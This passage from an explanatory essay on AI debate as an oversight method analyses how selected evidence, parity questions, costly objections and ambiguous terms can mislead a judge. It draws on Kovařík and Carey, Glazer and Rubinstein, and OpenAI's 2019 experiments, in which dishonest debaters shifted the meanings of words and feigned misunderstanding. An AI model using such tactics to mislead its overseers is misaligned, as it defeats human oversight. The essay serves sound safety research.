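These numbers depend on the doors being independent. A person who had seen 19 locked doors would suspect that somebody had locked up for the night, and would be fairly sure that the twentieth was locked too. When pieces of evidence are related and the judge knows it, the judge can learn a great deal about the rest from a sample. The worst cases in feature debate are questions where the judge can infer nothing about the missing piece from the pieces already shown.

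### Odd or even

Suppose the question is instead whether the number of locked doors is odd. The judge again considers each door equally likely to be locked or unlocked. Even when the judge knows 19 doors, the last is as likely to make the total odd as even, so the judge's belief stays at exactly 1/2 until the judge sees the twentieth. In a 19-round debate, either debater can prevent the judge from learning the answer by revealing no doors. Both do best to announce 1/2, and since the true value is always 0 or 1, the error is 1/2 in every world. Kovařík and Carey use this argument to prove the result about the expected error.

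How much the judge must see depends heavily on the rules of the debate. Under the error-pointing rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge needed 23 bits to settle whether a million bits contained an odd number of 1s. In feature debate, one debater would need a million turns to be sure of settling the same question.

A judge who ends at 1/2 has at least not been misled, and that answer amounts to the justified admission of ignorance that Irving and colleagues allow debaters to make. But in the ten-round debate about whether all the doors are locked, the judge ends at 0.1 percent, which looks like knowledge. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people would notice if debaters claimed ignorance so often that debate became useless, but might not notice a debater who should have claimed ignorance and didn't.

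Parity questions can also produce a judge who is always confident but keeps changing sides. Suppose there are 21 doors, all locked, and the judge thinks each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being locked. The judge expects no locked doors, and zero is even, so the judge's probability that the number of locked doors is odd starts at about 2 percent. Seeing the first locked door raises it to 98 percent, because the judge expects no more. Seeing the second lowers it to 2 percent again. As long as some doors remain unrevealed, the debater who speaks last can choose which answer the judge ends up favoring by revealing either another door or a carpet.

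A judge with an accurate prior would almost never meet this worst case, since the chance that all 21 doors are locked is 1 in 10⁶³. If the judge is well informed, it is much less worrying than the locked building. But Kovařík and Carey note that such behaviour might become normal with a biased judge. If locked doors are common but the judge is convinced that they are rare, the judge will be surprised repeatedly.

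### Objections that cost more to answer than to raise

Bob can also use up Alice's time. Suppose the question is whether a seller owns a house free of debt, and the seller does. Bob uses one turn to reveal a genuine mortgage deed. The seller paid off the mortgage in 12 yearly instalments, and Alice needs 12 turns to reveal all the receipts before the judge will again believe that the house is free of debt. In a debate of 100 rounds, Bob could make nine such objections and have 91 turns left, but Alice would need 108 turns to answer them, which is more than she has.

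Kovařík and Carey build this into their model by multiplying *f* by an extra factor *S*(*x*, *y*), where *x* and *y are* two further features. *S* is 0 if *x* is exactly 1 and *y* is not, and 1 otherwise. The judge considers an exact 1 so unlikely that the extra factor makes no difference at first. But if Bob reveals that *x* is 1, the judge's belief drops to 0, because Alice's answer can then hold only if *y* is also 1, which the judge considers unlikely. Alice then has to use a turn to reveal *y*. A stronger version requires *k* separate features to be 1 before the objection goes away, so Alice needs *k* replies to answer one move by Bob. She could reveal these features before he raises the objection, but this would take as many turns.

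If Bob speaks last, a single unanswered objection may be enough. Longer debates do not help much if he can find new objections as fast as Alice gains time to answer them. The number that matters is how many replies each objection requires, and the original question may have been quite simple. (If Alice could claim that the seller had repaid the mortgage and challenge Bob to name a missing payment, she might need only one receipt, but feature debate does not allow claims.)

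### Ten bad reactions and a thousand mild improvements

In a conjunction or a parity question, one missing feature can change the answer. Most questions depend less on any single feature, and people often settle them by weighing pros and cons, each with a weight that doesn't depend on the others. Kovařík and Carey think this is a reasonable approximation for choosing a car, and an especially good one for interpreting questionnaires that people filled in independently.

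When the pieces of evidence are independent given either answer, their weights in log-odds add up. Each debater then reveals the strongest pieces that favour its own side. The order of speaking makes no difference, so there is a single best answer to announce.

Two sums give the size of the error. With all the evidence, the log-odds for the true answer would be

prior + (all the weight for it) − (all the weight against it).

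The judge's final log-odds are

prior + (the weight shown for it) − (the weight shown against it).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

error = (the unshown weight for it) − (the unshown weight against it).

Only the difference between the two sides' unshown weights matters, not the amount of unshown evidence. If each side has 50 units of weight left when time runs out, the judge reaches the same probability as someone who has seen everything, even though the judge may have seen very little. That probability can still favor the wrong answer, because even complete evidence can be misleading.

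The rules don't ensure that the two remainders are equal. Suppose the question is whether a drug helps, and the evidence is 1,010 patient records. In 1,000 of them the patient improved slightly more than expected, and each such record adds 0.01 to the log-odds that the drug helps. In the other ten the patient had a bad reaction, and each such record subtracts 0.5. The judge starts at 50 percent. Together the records add 10 and subtract 5, so the log-odds end at +5, a probability of 99.3 percent that the drug helps.

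In a ten-round debate, Alice, who says that the drug helps, shows ten mild improvements, worth 0.1 in total. Bob shows all ten bad reactions, worth 5. The judge ends at −4.9, or 0.7 percent. The error in log-odds is 9.9, exactly the weight of the 990 records that Alice had no time to show. If the debate goes on, Bob spends his remaining turns on irrelevant facts, and the judge's belief slowly recovers:

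| Rounds | Records shown | Share of the records | Share of the weight | Probability that the drug helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2% | 34% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 110 | 11% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 300 | 310 | 31% | 53% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 510 | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 700 | 710 | 70% | 80% | 88.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

The judge's belief returns to 50 percent after 500 rounds and favors Alice after the next. Before then, the judge would have done better to ignore the debate. If Bob had no irrelevant facts and had to reveal mild improvements once his own records ran out, the belief would return to 50 percent after 255 rounds, but the judge would still have seen 510 records by then.

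Twenty records picked at random would have misled the judge far less. About 82 percent of the time, they would include no bad reactions, and the judge would end at 55 percent. With one bad reaction, the judge would end at 42 percent. Neither figure is close to 99.3 percent, but both are much closer to it than 0.7 percent is.

Irving and colleagues anticipated some trouble with arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence into a strong case, since a debater can lose over a single point. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They say this needs testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Stating confidence would not help Alice in the debate about the drug, because her problem is that she has 1,000 records and time for only ten. Bob never attacks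 her records, and she could accurately describe each one as weak evidence.

Opinion surveys give a similar result even though no single reply is strong evidence. Suppose 1,000 people have tried two versions of a product, 600 prefer the new one and 400 prefer the old one, and every reply has the same weight. In each round, one debater reveals a reply for the new version and the other reveals a reply for the old. These cancel out, so the judge stays at 50 percent until the replies for the old version run out, after 400 rounds and 800 replies. A random sample of 100 would usually have shown which version was ahead. Because the debaters choose which replies to reveal, the judge can't infer from them how common each kind of reply is, as they could from a random sample.

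### The same number of items with a different spread

The debate about the drug had 1,010 records, and after ten rounds the judge was badly wrong. If instead ten of the records each added 1 to the log-odds, ten each subtracted 0.5, and the other 990 had no bearing on the question, all the evidence would still add up to +5, or 99.3 percent. After ten rounds the judge would again have seen 20 records, but would now hold exactly the belief that all the evidence supports.

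Suppose the number of weak records grows a thousandfold but their total weight stays the same. There are then a million mild improvements worth 0.00001 each, and the same ten bad reactions worth 0.5 each. The judge's belief now takes 500,000 rounds to return to 50 percent, a thousand times as many as before, because the weight in favour of the truth is spread across a thousand times as many records. Adding irrelevant records would not have changed the number of rounds.

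The evidence on many important questions may be thinly spread. Whether a policy slightly reduces unemployment, or whether an employer tends to pass over older applicants, may depend on thousands of cases that each provide almost no evidence. A debater opposing the honest one needs only a handful of striking cases. Without a way to state a total, the honest debater can only keep adding cases one at a time.

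### When a few features matter most

Feature debate works well if the importance of the features falls off quickly. Kovařík and Carey prove this for a version in which each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature instead of its whole value. The first digit shows whether the feature lies in the lower or upper half of the range from 0 to 1, and each later digit halves the remaining range.

They assume that the first feature can change the answer by at most *L*/2, the second by at most *L*/4, the third by at most *L*/8, and so on, where *L* limits how much all the features together can change it. More exactly, for any two worlds *w* and *w*′,

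|*f*(*w*) − *f*(*w*′)| ≤ *L* × ( |*w*₁ − *w*₁′|/2 + |*w*₂ − *w*₂′|/4 + |*w*₃ − *w*₃′|/8 + … ).

A limit of this kind is called a Lipschitz condition. Under this one, Kovařík and Carey show that the error after *N* rounds is at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋^, where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. After 100 rounds, the bound is *L*/1,024. If the answer lies between 0 and 1 and *L* is 1, the judge's belief is then within about 0.001 of the truth, even though the world has infinitely many features.

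Either debater can guarantee this by revealing digits in a fixed order. The first pass reveals a digit of feature 1. The second reveals a digit each of features 1 and 2, the third a digit each of features 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After *n* passes, the judge knows *n* digits of the first feature, *n* − 1 of the second, and one of the *n*th. Each of these *n* features could still change the answer by at most *L*/2ⁿ⁺¹, and all the later features together could change it by at most *L*/2ⁿ. The total is

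(*n* + 2) × *L*/2ⁿ⁺¹.

A debate of 100 rounds has time for 13 passes, which take 91 turns and leave an uncertainty of 15*L*/16,384, or about *L*/1,092. The opponent can add further digits, which only narrow the range, but cannot widen it. (One inequality in the published proof is wrong, so for short debates the argument supports a somewhat weaker bound. At 100 rounds the stated bound holds.)

The judge has seen 13 of infinitely many features, which is a share of zero by count. But the first ten features account for 1,023 parts in 1,024 of the influence that all the features can have, so the judge has seen most of the evidence by weight. The result shows that a few items can contain most of that weight, not that a judge can do without it.

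It also requires the importance of features to decline steeply. Suppose a judge wants the unseen features to account for less than 1 percent of the total possible influence, and each reveal shows a whole feature. If each feature matters half as much as the one before, seven reveals are enough. If the importance of the *i*th feature falls as 1/*i*², it takes 61. If a million features all matter equally, it takes more than 990,000. The number of reveals needed therefore depends on how influence is spread across the features, which is hard to infer from the number of features.

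The judge benefits from the guarantee only if they know that further evidence matters less and less. In a sky survey, there might be a known limit on how much any faint object can affect the result, but in a court case the next document could overturn the conclusion drawn from all the earlier ones.

### A two-thirds majority and a majority of one

How the weight is spread across the evidence also matters when debaters can make claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice lists two-thirds of the papers as meeting that test. Bob does not know which of her claims are false, if any, so he picks a paper from her list at random and challenges it. If the assumption is not justified, at most half of the papers meet the test,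 so Alice must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Each random pick from her list therefore has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a false claim. After 16 picks, the chance that Bob has missed every false claim is at most about 1 percent.

If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, one false claim among the 50 would reverse the result. If Bob checks one of the 50 at random, he has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and he can be certain of finding it only by checking them all. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's case is too sensitive to small errors. They consider this a natural restriction when fuzzy human judgement is involved, but the rule also prevents Alice from defending a true claim supported by a majority of only one.

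Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computation. Li and colleagues assume limited computation, and the number of checks depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes about single items. They prove that no other rules can do substantially better if they treat human judgement as a black box, asking for judgements without using any knowledge of how people make them. With 99,999 papers instead of 99, a claimed two-thirds majority would still take about 16 picks to test to the same standard, but a claimed majority of one would take up to 50,000.

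## Whether the judge allows for the evidence having been selected

In the ten-round debate about the drug, the judge ended with a 0.7 percent probability that it helps, although the full set of 1,010 records supported 99.3 percent. One reason is that the judge in feature debate, as Kovařík and Carey note, treats each revealed item as if nobody had selected it. (The judge in the 2018 digit experiment, trained on random pixels, did much the same.)

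A judge who remembered that Bob wanted to win could have done far better. Bob runs out of bad reactions after ten rounds, so in the eleventh he reveals an irrelevant fact. If the judge knows that there are 1,010 records, and that each describes either a bad reaction or a mild improvement, then the unseen records must all describe mild improvements, because Bob would have shown another bad reaction if there were one. The judge can add up their weight without looking at them and reach 99.3 percent after 11 rounds, having seen 21 records. The judge in feature debate needed 501 rounds just to favour Alice.

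In the example of the 20 locked doors, the judge may not need to see any of them. Bob says that at least one door is unlocked, but he talks about the carpets instead of showing one. If Bob knows the state of every door, he would have shown the judge any unlocked door, so the judge can infer that they are all locked. This reasoning is less useful when the question is whether the number of locked doors is odd. No single door helps either side, so the judge learns nothing from Bob leaving one out.

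### Silence as an admission

Suppose every restaurant in a town has a hygiene score from 0 to 5 and can choose whether to display its certificate. A restaurant with a 5 displays it. Customers then take a missing certificate to mean a score of 4 or less, which gives restaurants with a 4 a reason to display theirs. The same reasoning applies to a 3, then a 2, then a 1. In the end only restaurants with a 0 have no reason to display their certificates, so customers can work out every score.

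In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker reasons strategically, understands the relevant variables and knows what the parties want. Competition is not generally enough if the decision-maker lacks that sophistication or knowledge, but it can reduce or even remove the need for both when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

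Debate is zero-sum, so the debaters' interests are directly opposed, but the judge still reached the wrong conclusion about the drug. Alice knew what the judge was missing but had no time to supply it. Opposed interests protect a naive judge only if the debater who is losing unfairly has time to correct the judge's mistake.

The later experiments with pictures fit the other half of Milgrom and Roberts' finding. On the handwritten digits, a single adviser did as well as two debaters once the judge had practised on such games and knew which answer the adviser was defending. The judge could learn how advisers select evidence because the experimenters had many pictures with known labels for it to practise on. It would be hard to give a judge the same practice on questions that people can't answer without debate.

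### Five aspects and two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein worked out how much a judge can infer from the debaters' choice of evidence in a very small debate. As in Chevaleyre and Maudet's example, there are five points, here called aspects, and the side that at least three of them support should win. The aspects are independent and count equally. This time the debaters, who know all five, choose which to raise. They can raise only aspects that support their own side and can't lie about them.

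The judge has time for two arguments in total and decides beforehand which arguments will win. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule that gives the wrong verdict in the fewest of the 32 possible cases.

Suppose only Alice speaks. If the judge accepts any two arguments, she wins wrongly in all ten cases in which she has exactly two aspects. The judge does better by requiring either two aspects from 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5. Anyone with three aspects has such a pair, so if Alice offers 1 and 4 instead, the judge can infer that she has no third. With this rule the judge makes four mistakes, the fewest possible with one speaker.

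If the debaters each make one argument at the same time, the best rule gives the wrong result in an average of five of the 32 cases. One such rule arranges the aspects in a circle and lets Bob win only if his aspect is next to Alice's. In ten of the cases, neither debater has a choice that is sure to win, and each wins half the time.

When Bob hears Alice's argument before choosing his own, the minimum falls to three. This rule achieves it:

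| Alice raises | Bob wins only if he answers with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Alice wins if she has an aspect and also has every aspect that Bob could use to answer it. The rule wrongly lets her win when she has only aspects 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, and wrongly makes her lose when she has only 1, 3 and 5.

A judge who only counted arguments would learn almost nothing from the same debate. In 30 of the 32 cases each side has an argument to make, so the count is tied at one each. Tossing a coin in those cases would give 15 mistakes on average, compared with three for a judge who sees the same amount of evidence but allows for the debaters having selected it.

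### Why the reply matters

If Alice raises aspect 1 and Bob answers with 2, he wins. If he answers with 3, he loses, although 2 and 3 carry the same weight. Under this rule, Bob would have answered with 2 if it supported him, so the judge can infer from his choice of 3 that 2 supports Alice. With 1 and 2, she needs only one of the two remaining aspects for a majority, and the probability that she has at least one is 75 percent.

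The judge can't capture this by ranking the aspects from strong to weak. Alice wins if she opens with aspect 1 and Bob answers with aspect 3, and she also wins if they swap aspects. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule for this debate treats some pair of aspects this way.

Glazer and Rubinstein also asked students at Tel Aviv University which replies would be most persuasive in a debate. In one question, the student is arguing that education has improved in most of the world's capitals, and an opponent has just shown that it got worse in Bangkok. The student has time to mention an improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no more than 21 percent chose any other city. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78 percent of a different group of 62 students chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners would take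 any other reply to Bangkok as an admission that education had got worse in Manila too, but they say this needs more research. The students were also choosing what to say, not judging a debate, so their answers don't show that listeners who think this way reach better verdicts.

Rules that are easy to state can also make the judge less accurate. If Bob must answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the region, the judge makes seven mistakes. With a single speaker who must name two cities from the same group, the judge makes only four. The judge also needs to know which convention the debaters are following. If Alice always names the first aspect that favours her and Bob names the next one that favours him, the judge can draw sensible conclusions from what they skip, but still makes seven mistakes.

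Under a different rule, the judge sees at most two of the five aspects and makes no mistakes. This rule lets Alice reveal an aspect that supports Bob, who must then answer with one that also supports him. The five aspects again form a circle. If Alice opens with an aspect that supports her, Bob has to answer with one of the next two. If she opens with one that supports him, he has to answer with the aspect just before it or one of the two just after. When he can't, the aspects he needed all support Alice, so she has at least three, counting her opening if it supports her. Whenever she has a majority, she has an opening he can't answer.

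### What the judge has to know

Seeing two of five aspects means seeing 40 percent of the evidence, and Glazer and Rubinstein say they are not offering a general theory of debates. A single exchange is unlikely to work as well with many more aspects. With five aspects, Alice has five possible openings to cover the ten ways that exactly three can favor her, while with eleven she would have eleven openings to cover the 462 ways that exactly six can. Longer debates would allow more combinations of moves, but the judge would still need to know which aspects exist before inferring anything from the ones left out.

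The drug example depends heavily on this knowledge. If there had been only 30 records, with the same ten bad reactions and 20 mild improvements, the first 11 rounds would have looked the same, but the correct probability would have been 0.8 percent instead of 99.3 percent. A judge who doesn't know the number of records can't tell from the records shown which case is the real one. *Strategic Argumentation* studies a similar problem, in which a decision-maker can verify a single expert's arguments but not how many arguments there are. In every equilibrium, a biased expert exaggerates the case for their preferred option but doesn't hide all the evidence against it.

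The judge also has to know what the debaters could have found. Suppose one document would prove Alice wrong if it existed, and Bob would find it and show it with probability *d*. If he shows nothing, the odds that there is no such document rise by a factor of

1/(1 − *d*).

When *d* is 0.99, his silence multiplies the odds by 100. But if Bob has time to read only 10,000 documents, picked at random from an archive of 10 million, *d* is at most 0.001 and his silence barely changes the odds.

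Small gaps in what Bob knows can also add up. Suppose that each door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, and that Bob has a 99 percent chance of knowing about each unlocked door. If there are 20 doors and Bob shows the judge no unlocked ones, the judge should think it 82 percent likely that all of them are locked. With 200 doors, the figure falls to 14 percent. Bob's silence is still strong evidence, because it was initially very unlikely that all 200 doors were locked, but the judge can no longer conclude that they are.

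Superhuman debaters should miss less, which makes their silence more informative. But the judge may have little idea how much they would miss. A judge who overestimates Bob's knowledge will be too reassured by his silence. The same error can hurt an honest debater, because a debater who has no evidence on some point looks just like one who is hiding it. Kovařík and Carey suggest extending their model to debaters who see the world imperfectly. They think this matters especially for questions about human preferences.

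As the debaters get further ahead of the judge, the judge may not know what kinds of evidence to expect. For instance, a judge who has never heard of a particular chemical safety test won't notice that Alice left out its result. Bob can reveal the result if it is bad for her, but if nobody ran the test, feature debate gives him no way to say so. Kovařík and Carey mention a possible second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but they warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question.

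*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a correct verdict does not limit what else debaters can convey to the judge by choosing which true claims to make.

### Silence after a specific claim

The judge has less to guess if Alice first says what the missing evidence contains. In another version of the five-aspect debate, Glazer and Rubinstein require her to name three aspects that she says support her, and Bob wins only if he shows that one of them supports him. The judge sees at most one aspect and makes no mistakes. If Bob shows nothing, the judge has to consider only why he didn't rebut those three aspects, not what he might have said about the other two.

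Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied when a judge can reach the full truth while knowing very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If the judge knows only that the speakers want different decisions, the speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little, because one of them will always want to correct a mistaken inference. The judge can therefore know much less than the customers reading hygiene certificates, but the speaker who wants to correct the mistake must have some way to prove the point.

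In the debate about the drug, Alice could say after 11 rounds that there are 989 more records, all of mild improvements. Bob could refute her by revealing one more bad reaction. If there were only 30 records in total, he could instead ask her to produce the thirty-first.

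## Whether a large body of evidence can be condensed into claims the judge can check

When Alice says that the other 989 records all describe mild improvements, she condenses them into one claim. Feature debate doesn't allow such claims, but the error-pointing debates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues depend on them. The theorems behind the two views don't contradict each other, because they assume different debate rules.

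### A million items under two rules

The middle column of the table below gives the number of items the honest debater may have to reveal to guarantee that the judge reaches the right answer. The last column assumes that the debaters can also make and challenge claims, that they know every item, and that they can carry out any computation.

| Question about a million items | Evidence only | Claims that the opponent can challenge |
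|---|---|---|
| Are all the doors locked? | 1,000,000 if they are, 1 if not | 1 door, which the debater who says no must name |
| Is the number of locked doors odd? | 1,000,000 | 23 bits, at most two of them about doors |
| What is the exact mean of a million numbers? | 1,000,000 | 20 averages and 1 number |
| Did a policy do more good than harm, given a million documents? | Up to 1,000,000, but far fewer if a few documents carry most of the weight | No general figure |

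Once debaters can make claims, the judge only needs enough evidence to decide between two statements that can't both be true, rather than enough to establish the answer from the evidence alone. If Bob says that one of the million doors is unlocked, Alice can ask which one. If he names door 612,004, the judge can check his claim by trying that door.

Kovařík and Carey accept that "commitments and high-level claims seem critical for the success of debate." In their version of the photograph game, the debaters continue until one of them contradicts their own answer, contradicts something they said earlier, or says something specific enough for the judge to verify. They expect that having to stay consistent will favour whoever is describing the real world, but they don't prove it. They suggest modelling such debates with a Bayesian network, which links claims by their probabilities, but note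 that these networks are hard to obtain and require a lot of computation.

The last row of the table is the difficult one to fill in, because the debaters would need to group the documents under claims that the judge understands and knows how to combine.

### Averages, groups and medians

Irving and colleagues say that summary and challenge works perfectly for addition, as in the charity's accounts. Even an average, which is nearly as simple, requires the judge to understand more.

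Suppose a health service has records of a million hospital visits, and Bob claims that the mean wait was 40 minutes. He breaks this down into a mean of 30 minutes at city hospitals and 50 minutes at rural ones. These average to 40 only if both groups have the same number of visits. If nine visits in ten were to city hospitals, the overall mean would be 32. So the judge has to know that larger groups count for more, and Bob has to commit to the sizes of the groups as well as their means.

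The groups also need clear boundaries. If nobody has defined "city hospital", Bob can count a slow hospital on the edge of town as a city hospital when Alice disputes the city figure, and as a rural one when she disputes the rural figure. Splitting the visits by record number would prevent this.

Some summaries can't be combined. For example, the judge can't calculate the overall median wait from the separate medians for city and rural hospitals. The debaters can instead count the visits in each group that took less than 38 minutes and those that took more. The judge can add these counts, and 38 minutes is the overall median if half of all visits fall on each side.

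If the judge needs only an approximate mean, a debate may be unnecessary. For numbers between 0 and 1, a random sample of 10,000 gives the mean to within 0.01 about 95 percent of the time, however many numbers there are.

### Considerations that don't add up

Suppose a city is deciding whether to charge drivers for entering the centre and whether to run extra buses. The evidence is a million pages of traffic counts, accounts and letters. On some agreed scale of benefit, the charge alone would score −2, because the existing buses are full. The extra buses alone would score −1, because most people would still drive. Together, they would score +6.

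Bob opposes the plan. He argues that the charge alone would do harm and the buses alone would do harm, so the plan would do harm. Both claims about the separate measures are true, so Alice can open any page behind them without finding his mistake, which was to add the two harms together.

Alice can challenge the addition instead. If another city has introduced both measures together, its results may settle the matter. Otherwise the judge has to decide which debater's account of how drivers will behave is more believable, possibly without a page of evidence that settles it.

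In 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people who understood a question well, before judges who didn't. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they presented their own, so the team changed the rules to have both debaters present a case at the same time and then attack each other's.

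Li and colleagues have everyone agree before the debate starts on the rule for combining claims. A debater who breaks a claim into parts loses at once if the judge can't verify that the parts would settle it. This would stop Bob from adding the two effects if the judge could tell that they interact. But it would also stop an honest debater from defending a true conclusion if the judge couldn't verify how it follows from the evidence.

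### A million documents in three levels

If the debaters have a rule the judge can verify, the number of checks may grow much more slowly than the evidence. Suppose Alice sorts a million documents into 100 topics, each with 100 subtopics of 100 documents. The agreed rule is that a claim holds if most of the claims directly below it hold. Suppose also that Li and colleagues' limit on sensitivity requires her to claim, every time, that at least 67 of the 100 hold.

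If her conclusion is false, Bob picks one of the 67 topics that she counts in her favour and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim, as with the two-thirds majority of papers. He does the same with the subtopics and then with the documents, so he reaches a false claim about a single document at least once in 64 debates. After 293 debates, the chance that Alice has escaped every time is at most 1 percent. The judge has looked at 293 documents out of a million. (If Bob knew which claims were false, one debate would be enough.)

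With 100 million documents and a fourth level, reaching the same confidence would take about 1,180 debates, so a hundredfold increase in the evidence requires only about four times as many checks. The saving disappears if every claim must hold. A single bad document could then make the conclusion false, and Bob's chance of reaching that document in the three-level debate would be 1 in a million.

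Li and colleagues treat the human judgement of each document as correct by definition. If a judge instead wrongly rejected one true claim in 100 at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 293 debates about 95 percent of the time. A rule that allowed her some losses would protect her, but would need more debates to catch a dishonest debater.

### Weak evidence and stated confidence

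Yes-or-no claims don't suit arguments made of many weak pieces of evidence. For these arguments, Irving and colleagues proposed stating a confidence for each point.

In the debate about the drug, stating her confidence would help Alice if she could also make claims about totals. She could say that there are 1,000 mild improvements, each adding 0.01 to the log-odds, for a total of 10. Bob couldn't defeat her by pointing out that a single record is weak evidence, because she would already have said so.

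But small overstatements add up. Suppose the bad reactions weigh 12 in total, so that all the evidence gives the drug a 12 percent chance of helping. Alice, now the dishonest debater, says that each mild improvement weighs 0.015 instead of 0.010. Her total rises from 10 to 15, and the judge's estimate rises to 95 percent. Bob can challenge any of these records, since she has overstated them all. But he has to convince the judge that the record is 1.010 times as likely if the drug helps, not 1.015 times, and hardly anyone could judge that. Bob would do better to challenge the total, if he has something to compare it with, such as patients who took a placebo.

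Irving and colleagues point out that a judge may have to understand how probabilities work before a debater can combine evidence correctly. If the judge doesn't, the debater has to persuade them that the method is sound, which may be impossible.

### Ten tests that share an assumption

Adding up weights is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given either answer. Suppose ten tests all suggest that an AI system is safe, and each result is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. A judge who starts at 50 percent and treats the tests as independent ends at 99.998 percent. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, so that the other nine were bound to agree with the first, the correct figure is 75 percent. The judge could make this mistake even after checking that every test was accurately reported.

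Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider plans to have AI agents research whether the next generation of agents is safe, which require somebody to combine all the results into one probability. They argue that this probability could be catastrophically wrong even if no single piece of evidence is, because the results share assumptions and methods, and the agents share training data. More research could increase the error, since a larger body of results can contain more connections that nobody notices. They say that debate may not work here because existing methods "do not have a good solution" for combining correlated evidence. Irving co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 proposal for debate.

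Bob can still help by naming the shared assumption, without going through all 45 pairs of tests in front of the judge. But the judge then has to decide how heavily the tests depend on that assumption. Depending on the answer, the right probability for the conclusion could be anywhere from 75 to 99.998 percent, and checking a single test more carefully won't narrow that range much.

### Plausible days and an implausible year

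A dishonest debater can also use chance events to mislead with claims that are each plausible, as in the run of 1,000 heads. Suppose the question is whether a reservoir will run dry within a year, and each day has an even chance of rain. Alice wants the answer to be yes, so she describes a simulated year that starts with 60 dry days. The chance of a year starting that way is less than one in a billion billion.

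Irving and colleagues suggest that the honest debater could point to a statistic that looks wrong, here the length of the dry spell. But Alice could choose a year with a normal number of dry days and no unusual dry spells, arranged so that the reservoir still runs out in August. Irving and colleagues doubt that there is always a statistic that reveals such a choice.

Bob could reply with another plausible year in which the reservoir stays full. This would show that one simulated year can't settle the question, but a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a typical year.

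If the question fixed the random numbers in advance, there would be only one correct year to describe. Irving and colleagues think that AI systems probably couldn't learn to debate this way, especially if small differences in the weather grow quickly. The question could instead be how many of a million simulated years end with an empty reservoir. Because the answer is a count, the debaters could narrow down their disagreement by repeatedly halving the set of years, but they would need to know the right count for every group of years in dispute.

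### Two primes between 5 and 10

A judge can't check a claim without knowing what it means, and Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI found that dishonest debaters could take advantage of this. They used short but confusing problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. They wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In early debates with few rules, dishonest debaters avoided awkward questions by pretending not to understand them. Even capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate weren't reliable.

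The team then made debaters break their arguments into two to four claims, and each new round dealt with one disputed point. This made it easier to focus on a flaw, but the 250-character limit on each argument left a lot of room for ambiguity.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but Bob says there are five, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Alice says there is only one prime between 5 and 10, Bob replies that he meant to include 5. If she says he counted 5 twice, he replies that "between" excludes it. No single meaning of "between" answers both objections.

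The same thing happened in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water spills over only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increases, which it doesn't. The debater used whichever meaning of "displacement" suited the point under attack. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this was hard to do in a few words and didn't work reliably.

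A large body of evidence makes ambiguity harder to avoid. Barnes and colleagues point out that a small piece of an argument is likely to become ambiguous when it is taken out of context. The judge can't simply punish ambiguity, because the honest debater will be ambiguous too.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Alice could ask Bob what he means, but he might tailor his answer to the point she is attacking. Barnes and colleagues therefore let her question a copy of Bob as he was when he made the claim, which they call cross-examination.

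The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't tell which meaning will help its side. If it answers that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, Alice challenges the claim that there are two such primes, and if it includes 5, she challenges the step from the two counts to the total. If she asks several copies and they disagree, she shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes.

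Cross-examination also helps with material too large to describe in full. When debaters split the history of a simulated system in half, Bob has to say what state the system was in at the midpoint. If a full description is longer than the debate, he can give only a vague one, which may fit a huge number of states. Some of these fit the first half of the history and others fit the second, even if none fits both. With cross-examination, Alice can ask a copy of Bob about any single detail of the state. The copies' answers commit Bob to the details, even though the description the judge reads is short and vague.

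In complexity theory, this extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The argument works only if Alice knows how Bob's copies will answer, so that she can tell which half contains the error. Barnes and colleagues assume she does, because both debaters are copies of the same system.

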